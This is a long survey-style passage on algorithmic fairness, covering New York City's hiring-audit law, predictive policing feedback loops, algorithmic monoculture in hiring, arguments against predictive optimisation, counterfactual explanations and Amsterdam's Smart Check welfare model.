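For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as job seekers might. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, including a few added after the researchers contacted employers. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

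The missing reports don't prove that any employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 firms that answered the researchers, 23 said it didn't. A lawyer told ION Analytics, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, that several clients had set audits aside after the city's final rules narrowed the definition of a covered tool, on the grounds that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a firm that broke the law from one that had no duty under it. A bank examiner, unlike an outsider, could have asked to see how each firm used its software.

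Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have good reason to withhold a bad result, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published disparity could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim. The interviews can't show how common this is, but withheld audits are a more plausible explanation for the good published results than an almost complete absence of disparities.

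Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the most complete count in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the country by revenue, had a published audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

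Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing demographic data could often hide a failure of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 200 of the 400 men in an audit and 170 of the 400 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.85, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Another 100 men and 100 women don't state their sex, and the tool selects 60 of those men and 30 of those women. With everyone included, the rates are 52% for men and 40% for women, and the ratio falls to 0.77.

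Enforcement of the law relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to make one, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. The city may now be more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the enforcing agency has a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

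### Fairness work at technology companies

Many products of technology companies, such as search engines and speech recognition, fall outside these laws. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues gave an early account of fairness work on such products in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners. Researchers had mostly offered ways to correct a model trained on a fixed dataset, but practitioners more often wanted help deciding what data to collect, because they usually tried to fix problems by improving the data. Many had no demographic information about their users, and some learned of problems only from complaints or news reports.

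Choosing what to measure was also hard. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners at three technology companies, who struggled to choose performance measures and decide which groups to compare. A lender's model has an obvious good outcome, getting the loan, but a photo-captioning system can fail in many ways, and the people it describes may not be its users. Business priorities also influenced these choices, so teams could end up testing for the most valuable customers before the people most at risk.

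One response was the checklist. Madaio and others designed one with 48 practitioners for an earlier study, published in 2020. Fairness work often depended on a few committed employees who raised problems on their own initiative. The practitioners thought a checklist could give these employees formal backing and prompt discussion at set points in a project. They also worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking, which would resemble the defensive paperwork at some lenders.

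According to Black and colleagues, newer studies of practitioners increasingly repeat one another's findings, and lenders share many of the problems they describe. Fair lending staff still have to persuade colleagues informally, and one lawyer asked colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing. The main difference is that lenders reliably have a team and a required procedure, both of which technology companies may lack. Regulation probably explains much of this difference, although lenders also have simpler products and decades more experience.

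Neither kind of organisation has good tools for handling many groups at once. One engineer described checking credit models across a two-by-seven grid of groups, where a change that narrows one gap can widen another. Theorists have methods for this, including multicalibration, but few people who work at lenders could use them without specialist help.

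## What do fairness measures miss once a model is in use?

Firms usually test a model by comparing its outputs with recorded outcomes. This doesn't measure how people use the outputs, how the resulting decision affects the person, how it changes the data the model is next trained on, or how many other firms use the same model.

### Five abstraction errors

Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings, a habit known as abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction misleads fairness researchers because fairness is a property of a court or a workplace, not of the software it uses. The group, several of whom build fairness methods, describes five traps that researchers can fall into as a result.

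The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. For example, a risk tool only advises a judge, who may or may not follow its advice. Suppose a tool wrongly rates 20% of harmless defendants as high risk in each of two groups, so its false positive rates are equal. If judges release half of those wrongly rated defendants in one group but only a quarter in the other, they jail 10% of harmless defendants in the first group and 15% in the second.

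The portability trap is moving a method to a setting its designers didn't have in mind. Selbst and colleagues compare this to French engineers' light bulbs and generators, which failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villages shared generators or paid for electricity. A method that is fair for hiring may fail in a bail court, and even two courts may have different concerns.

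The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal, but firing her for poor work may be legal. She loses her job either way, so a measure based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two cases.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. A tool that predicts reoffending may lead judges to see sentencing mainly as a way to keep dangerous people locked up, and to give less weight to rehabilitation. Defendants may also learn to lie on the tool's questionnaire, for instance about how many of their friends have been arrested.

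The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer to a problem must be technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default, and might then not need a risk tool.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers go through the list backwards, starting with whether to build anything. They admit that nobody can model a whole society, and ask designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge's response. They argue from examples, which show how a fairness guarantee can fail but not how often.

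### Who follows the score?

Some evidence suggests that people use scores unevenly. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a risk tool rated low or moderate risk. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

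In an online experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour, and showed some of them a risk score. Seeing the score led people to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

Neither study establishes why this happens. Kentucky's judges may have known things about a case that the data left out, and online volunteers lack a judge's training and responsibility. But both results mean that auditors have to examine the final decisions as well as the scores.

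### When a fairness constraint hurts the group

A loan can harm the person who gets it, even if the lender follows its model exactly. A borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit score and may find it harder to borrow again. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how fairness criteria affect a disadvantaged group once these later effects are taken into account. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to propose equal opportunity as a fairness criterion two years earlier.

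Let π(*x*) be the share of a group with credit score *x*, τ(*x*) the chance that the lender approves someone with that score, and Δ(*x*) the expected change in that person's score after getting a loan. The group's average score then changes by

Δμ = Σ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*).

In the simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the score on average only if the borrower's chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

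The outcome curve plots Δμ against the share of the group the lender approves. The lender approves the best applicants first, so each additional borrower gains less than the one before. The curve rises until the next borrower has a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls, possibly below zero. The table shows this for a made-up group of 1,000 people in five bands of 200.

| Share of the group approved | Chance of repaying in the last band added | Change in the group's average score |
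|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 80% | +16.5 |
| 60% | 70% | +18.0 |
| 80% | 20% | −3.0 |
| 100% | 10% | −28.5 |

The lender from earlier sections, with its threshold of 0.75, stops at 40%. A default costs this lender three times what a repayment earns it, but lowers the borrower's score by only twice as much as a repayment raises it. The lender therefore needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does to gain from a loan on average, so as long as it pursues only profit, its lending can't lower the group's average score.

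If the lender also serves a second group, nine times as large, whose five bands repay at rates of 95%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 50%, it will want to approve 80% of that group. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same share of both groups, and it would lose more by turning away good borrowers in the large group than by making bad loans in the small one. So it approves 80% of the small group too, including 200 people with a 20% chance of repaying. The small group's average score falls by 3 points, whereas it would have risen by 16.5 without the constraint.

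Equal opportunity works much better in this example. The lender approves 88% of the repayers in the large group, and it can approve the same share of repayers in the small group by lending to about 59% of that group overall, which is close to the top of the curve. But Liu and colleagues proved that the ranking can reverse, with equal opportunity doing harm and demographic parity helping. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group, if that group's repayers already had the higher approval rate.

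"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also applied its model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity didn't. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered it, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone.

The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. It also leaves out what the borrower does with the money, such as buying a car to get to work. If the lender underestimates how many people in a group would repay, it already lends them too little, so a fairness constraint is more likely to help. The results therefore show only that a constraint can backfire, not that it usually does. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming directly for the top of the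 outcome curve, within a limit on lost profit. That requires good predictions of how loans affect people, which lenders have had little reason to develop.

### How patrols create the data that send more patrols

A lender sees repayments only from people it approved, and police officers discover crime only where they go. Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols, and the crimes those patrols find become new records. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California, using the method of PredPol, a commercial product. The software kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated true rates of drug crime.

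Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using a model of one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B.

1. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B.
2. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the matching neighbourhood.
3. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour.
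4. The next morning they draw from the updated urn.

Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If B gets a share *s* of the patrols, its share of the new records is

0.11*s* / (0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)).

B's share of new records is always larger than *s*, its share of patrols, as long as both places get some patrols. With half the patrols, B accounts for 52% of the new records, so its share of patrols rises slightly. With 90% of the patrols, it accounts for 91%. In the long run B gets all the patrols, even though its crime rate is only one percentage point higher. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on chance early on. In that case, if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

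An auditor who checked the predictions against police records might find nothing wrong. The software predicts crime in B, and almost all the recorded crime is in B because the officer went there.

Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues compared the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The estimated crime rates would justify sending 57% of patrols to the first area. When the data included only officers' discoveries, that area eventually got 100%. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives it about 60%.

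They also proposed correcting the data by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police discard 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. When the crime rates are equal, the police then add records from both places at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the true rates, although the predictions still varied a lot from run to run.

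The proof assumes that a visiting officer finds crime at the true rate and that residents report it at the true rate. If officers stop and search people more readily in one neighbourhood, the records remain skewed after the correction. Ensign and colleagues concede that their remedy might then fail. They also assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which is a question of policy.

### When many employers use the same model

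A fairness test normally covers one firm's model, but an applicant usually applies to several firms. If they all use the same model, they can all make the same mistake about her. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing a hiring algorithm can be bad for employers too. In their model, two firms each hire one person, and each can rank candidates using its own method or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, the people they hire can be worse on average than if each had used its own method, because two independent rankings together contain more information than a single shared one.

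Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman were more concerned about applicants. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they argued that shutting the same people out of many opportunities is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) called this pattern "outcome homogenisation" and proposed that it increases when systems share components, such as training data, even if the finished models differ.

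The best measurement comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses about 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who played like a group of at least 50 of the employer's current staff. The models recommended 58% of applications, and employers were unlikely to look at the rest.

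Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, compared with less than one in 5,000 by the same rough calculation. The researchers made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more people rejected by every position they applied to than chance would produce.

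They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when they restricted each person to positions linked by shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, it would have taken 10.

Not all of this excess is due to monoculture, because a person who lacks something that many employers want would do badly with separate assessors too. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues analysed data from an earlier experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. They found no more blanket rejections than chance predicts. However, the experiment's designers had made the applications about equally appealing, so there was little difference in merit to cause repeated rejections.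 The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the pymetrics pattern comes from having a single vendor.

The same data show how pooling can hide racial disparities. The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's selection rate failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate divided by the white rate, all positions together | 0.90 | 0.91 |
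| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

When all positions are combined, the vendor easily passes the four-fifths rule. New York City's guidance on its audit law allows audits to combine data from several employers in this way. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so the researchers think they missed some affected positions.

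Hedden and Raghavan (2026) challenge the moral objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. One candidate ends up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, and if the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person either way. A firm whose first choice has taken another job will hire its second, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all.

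This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture must increase unemployment, but it only partly answers the pymetrics findings, which concern who gets considered by a human. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is worth little if it doesn't lead to a job. They also argue that sharing an algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole racial group if every available algorithm would rank some group last. If none would, sharing one rules out that kind of exclusion, while a mix of algorithms could still produce it by accident.

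They take the loss of information more seriously, though they note that one algorithm could recover it by combining many others. Other theoretical results are mixed. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a model in which monoculture makes firms worse off but can leave applicants better off on average, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the market it studies.

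Organizations that buy models from different suppliers may still not make independent decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes, and simulates the effect on hiring. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that biases shared by such models lead to higher rates of blanket rejection for some groups than for others.

### Does a statistic narrow the idea of justice?

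Critics from the humanities and social sciences object to more than missing variables. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 critical works published between 2015 and 2021. A common complaint is that people apply fairness measures without questioning the institution's purpose. Ben Green and Lily Hu, for example, argue that using even an accurate, calibrated prediction of reoffending punishes black defendants for having lived in circumstances that lead to crime. Equalising error rates doesn't address whether a court should jail people on the basis of such predictions.

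Anna Lauren Hoffmann traces the problem to American discrimination law, from which the field took many of its terms. In her view, both the law and the field focus on individual wrongdoers and on how institutions distribute a few goods, such as jobs and loans. They pay less attention to how society gives some groups their advantages, or to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

When American civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers setting prices by risk class, Rodrigo Ochigame writes, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a technical subject best left to experts. The argument shifted from whether insurers should sort people by risk to whether they sorted them accurately, which helped the industry avoid regulation. A company today could use a good fairness score in the same way.

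Remedies can also cause harms that are easy to miss. Many researchers recommend collecting more data about a group that a model predicts badly. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that such proposals treat data collection as neutral, although the groups concerned have often already been under heavier surveillance. A lender could narrow its error gap by demanding more personal information from black applicants alone. Cooper wants researchers to state such value judgements as openly as their mathematical assumptions, and to check whether their conclusions still hold when the judgements change. For instance, a researcher could limit how much extra data a lender may collect and see how much fairness it can still achieve.

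Rediet Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and three colleagues replied to this kind of criticism in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They accept that technical work often treats an unjust status quo as fixed, but argue that it can still help people who want fundamental change, without researchers having to claim they have solved a problem. It can measure the problem precisely, force institutions to state their aims, show what technology can't do, and draw public attention to an old injustice.

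Earlier research supports much of this. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how far a hospital tool underestimated black patients' needs, and the impossibility theorems proved that no adjustment to COMPAS could satisfy everyone. The work on lending and policing in this section also used mathematics to expose harms that a standard fairness test would miss. The reply answers Ochigame's worry less well, because researchers don't control how companies use their measures. A diagnosis also doesn't oblige anyone to act. The hospital tool's manufacturer began work on a better target after seeing the results, but some employers in New York paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it.

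## When is it unfair to decide by prediction at all?

The chapter on legitimacy in Barocas and colleagues' textbook asks whether anyone should use an automated method in a given setting at all. It opens with three cases in which something seems wrong even if the system treats all groups alike. A student gets a perfect score for a creative essay she is proud of, then learns that a computer graded it. A court tool rates a defendant as likely to miss his hearing because similar people missed theirs, although he intends to go. A social media company locks a user out, won't say why and won't hear an appeal.

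They think this question comes before any comparison of groups, because if an institution is fundamentally unjust, arguing about how it distributes its decisions wastes time and may make the institution look more respectable. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, one of the three, asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, and that practice would still need a justification.

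### What the software automates

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* compares automated decisions with those of bureaucracies. It rejects the comparison with individual people, which defenders of automation often make when they argue that human minds are black boxes too. Employers, lenders and colleges rarely let one person decide alone. Because individuals are inconsistent and prejudiced, these institutions use bureaucracies with written rules, assigned roles and ways to appeal. Software that takes over a bureaucracy's work should offer the same protections.

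These protections guard against arbitrary decisions. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman distinguish two meanings of the word. A decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent, as when identical applicants get different answers from different officials. A consistent decision can also be arbitrary if there is no good reason for it, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Automation helps with one problem or the other, depending on what the software automates.

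| What the software automates | Example | What improves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying rules that people wrote | Checking who qualifies for benefits | Everyone faces the same rules | Coding errors, and no room for facts the rules didn't foresee |
| Imitating past human judgements | Grading essays as teachers did | Less variation between graders | The model copies prejudices, or rewards long words instead of good arguments |
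| Finding a rule that predicts an outcome | Admitting applicants with the highest predicted college grades | Each criterion counts only as far as it predicts the outcome | The college has to fit all its aims into one target variable |

One system for allocating home carers shows how rigid written rules can become in software. Its form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an amputee.

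When officials decide by prediction, they choose a target and let the data determine how much each criterion counts, instead of debating the weights themselves. Having to choose a target can expose muddled policies. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially high rents, though helping such households seems closer to the programme's purpose, and the authorities rarely explained why. Choosing a target would have forced them to say what they wanted. But a college that values leadership, need and unusual experience would struggle to combine them in one number.

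### Being judged by other people's records

An insurer may charge a skilled driver more because she owns a red sports car and other owners of such cars have more accidents. She may demand to be judged as an individual, but the legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that this is possible. Even if she lets the insurer record her driving, it has to look at how often other people with similar recordings crashed. Her real complaint is that the insurer ignored relevant information.

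Schauer thinks a decision maker may stop collecting information when it costs more than it is worth. The textbook questions whose costs and benefits count, since the insurer will weigh these from its own point of view. It also notes that people would often find it easy to supply relevant facts, but an automated form may have no place for them.

Using a criterion can seem wrong even when it predicts accurately. Many American states limit how much car insurers may consider events such as the death of a spouse or child, although the resulting hardship may make a claim more likely. These laws reflect the idea that people shouldn't pay for things they couldn't control. Nobody could apply that idea strictly, because most useful inputs, such as income, depend partly on choice and partly on luck.

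The chapter also discusses how accurate a model must be before an institution may rely on it, but gives no threshold. Models in use typically have an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8, which means that, given one person who will have the predicted outcome and one who won't, they rank the two in the wrong order 20–30% of the time. A child protection agency might prevent some needless separations with such a model, but it would still separate other families by mistake.

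### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) turned these doubts into a general argument in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college does this when it admits applicants by predicted grades, but not when it uses machine learning to imitate its admissions officers. Police who use predictions to choose where to patrol also fall outside the definition.

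The four authors reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They studied eight with serious consequences: COMPAS, Allegheny County's child-maltreatment tool, HireVue's job assessments, EAB's student dropout predictions, Upstart's loans, Facebook's suicide predictions, the hospital tool that predicted cost, and Velogica's life-insurance scores. Developers commonly promised accuracy, fairness and savings. The paper raises seven objections to these promises.

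A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a college can tutor one of two students. The first has a 90% chance of dropping out because she is moving to another city, and tutoring would lower it to 88%. The second has a 50% chance because he is failing mathematics, and tutoring would lower it to 20%. A model that predicts dropout would rank her first, although tutoring would reduce his risk fifteen times as much. A decision can also change the outcome, as when setting high bail for a defendant predicted to reoffend makes reoffending more likely.

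The target variable may also differ from what the institution cares about, as with the hospital tool. Allegheny County wants to prevent maltreatment, but its tool predicts foster placements and repeated reports, which depend partly on what neighbours and officials do.

Another objection is that the training data may not match the place where an institution uses the model. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds lead judges to detain too many people.

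Even with suitable data, much of social life is hard to predict, and developers may overstate what they have achieved. The paper's clearest example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, the health software company that sold it, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

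The fifth objection is that technical corrections can't remove unfairness between groups. The impossibility theorems mean that developers must choose between fairness criteria, and adjusting a model doesn't change what causes base rates to differ. "Against Predictive Optimization" favours helping defendants attend hearings over equalising a court's errors in predicting who will miss them.

Deciding by prediction can also be unfair when people have no right to contest the decision. A fault in the Allegheny tool gave some families wrong scores, and the families had no way to find out. Explaining decisions and reviewing appeals takes staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

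Finally, people respond to how institutions measure them. American transplant officials considered allocating kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain. Younger patients would usually gain more, so someone whose kidneys were failing might have had less reason to protect them, because needing a transplant sooner would improve the chance of getting one. This was one reason for rejecting the plan.

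### Who should have to prove what?

The authors found some evidence for every objection in all eight systems. But in 34 of the 56 combinations, the evidence was partial, meaning it came from a similar system or from their own reasoning. All the evidence for Velogica was partial. They blame companies' secrecy for much of this, which is plausible but doesn't make up for the missing evidence. They also chose the eight systems for their importance and available documentation, so the results don't show how common the problems are elsewhere.

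Wang and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on developers and users, who would have to justify a system before deploying it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. They offer 27 questions for this purpose. A system that can't deliver the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency fails their minimum test of legitimacy. In the draft they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the journal version (2024) they instead describe it as failing on its own terms.

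The presumption is stronger when a government makes the decision, when the consequences are severe, when the decision imposes a burden such as detention, and when people can't go elsewhere. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs little justification. For more serious decisions, Wang and colleagues suggest simpler models, broad categories or lotteries among qualified applicants. They favour the way the United States first distributed COVID-19 vaccines, by categories such as age and occupation. People could understand and debate those categories, and officials could use them both to reward health workers for the risks they had taken and to protect the people most likely to die.

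### Are human decisions any better?

An official who decides without a model is usually predicting too, and often predicts worse. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average. Depending on the analysis, statistical methods did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%.

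Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about New York City judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed appearances. These figures come from a simulation, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released.

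Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with little or no criminal-justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and that a formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found that people's accuracy depended on conditions that judges rarely have, such as immediate feedback after each prediction. When the researchers removed the feedback or gave people more information, algorithms usually did better than they did.

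Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement can be noisy, costly and biased, but they argue that institutions have options other than an unaided person or a complex model. Across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. Much of the evidence for statistical judgement therefore supports simple formulas just as well. The textbook adds the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's reply that institutions require officials to give reasons precisely because human thinking is hard to inspect.

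This answers the claim that a model needs no explanation because people can't explain themselves either. It helps less when an agency must choose between a flawed model and flawed staff. Wang and colleagues did not test human decision makers against the same seven objections, and several would apply. For example, managers reward the wrong qualities, and candidates learn to flatter interviewers. Wang and colleagues accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including abandoning it, would cause serious harm. An agency can only find that out by comparing the actual alternatives.

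Some economists reply that many decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and others gave the example of taking an umbrella, which doesn't affect whether it rains. Their main practical example was hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who soon dies. They estimated that operating on lower-risk patients instead of the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

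Wang and colleagues object that avoiding each futile operation would make nearly four people wait unnecessarily. That count leaves out the patients who would get the operations instead. Their better objection is that a model of who will die doesn't show who would benefit most from surgery, or what risks a patient would accept. Wang and the three colleagues have since written a paper with 31 other researchers (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls for developers to design and evaluate such systems as interventions instead of isolated predictions.

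### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation can make a decision easier to contest by telling a refused applicant what change would have led to approval. American credit law has long required something similar, the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Counterfactual explanations appeal to lenders because lenders can give them without publishing or simplifying their models.

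Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020) examined what these explanations take for granted in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Suppose an applicant just below the lender's threshold could have qualified with $5,000 more income or two more years in her job. To report the smaller change, the lender has to compare dollars with years. It could divide each change by how much applicants typically vary. If they vary by $20,000 in income and four years in a job, the income change is a quarter of the usual variation and the job change is half. The lender would then tell her to earn more, although staying in her job for two more years might be far easier for her.

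The advice also assumes that she can change each input with a separate action. If she changes jobs to earn more, her time in the job falls to zero, and the lender may still refuse her. An evening job might raise her income but interfere with other parts of her life, such as caring for her children. The lender may replace its model before she has followed the advice, or approve her at an interest rate she can't afford. In an unusual model, raising her income too much could lower her score.

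Fixing these problems creates others. To give useful advice, the lender would have to learn more about the applicant's life, which intrudes on her privacy, or decide for her which changes are reasonable, which undermines the autonomy the explanation was meant to respect. The lender also has considerable power because it chooses which reasons to reveal. If it reveals many, people can reconstruct the model, or game it by changing an input without becoming more likely to repay. The applicant also learns from such an explanation how to satisfy the rule, but not whether the rule is justified.

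### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to meet most of these demands before using a model on welfare applicants. The Netherlands had good reason for caution because an earlier national system had helped officials wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, flagged applications that might contain errors for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, staff reviewed each flagged application and made the final decision.

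The city chose a type of model that people can inspect, gave it 15 inputs, left out nationality, sex and age, and consulted outside experts. In March 2022, its council of welfare recipients and advocates called the model disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council wanted the city to stop, but the city went ahead.

Journalists later obtained the model and summary results. The table shows the first version and comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

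| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This differs from equalising the false positive rates in the third row. In these data, about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group, the false positive rates would still be about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants.

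The developers then reweighed the training data, much as Kamiran and Calders had proposed. On earlier applications, this nearly removed the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, but it widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The official in charge ended the pilot that November, saying he could not have justified continuing with such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To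 Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Opponents can say that the city followed the standard advice and still failed. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. Smart Check therefore partly imitated caseworkers, so it wasn't a pure case of predictive optimisation. Correcting the model for one group also didn't make it fair to others or keep it fair on new applications.

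Supporters can point to more ordinary causes. More than half the training cases needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the model's threshold was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may account for some of that bias. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the gap would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The project's manager wanted another year to test and improve the model.

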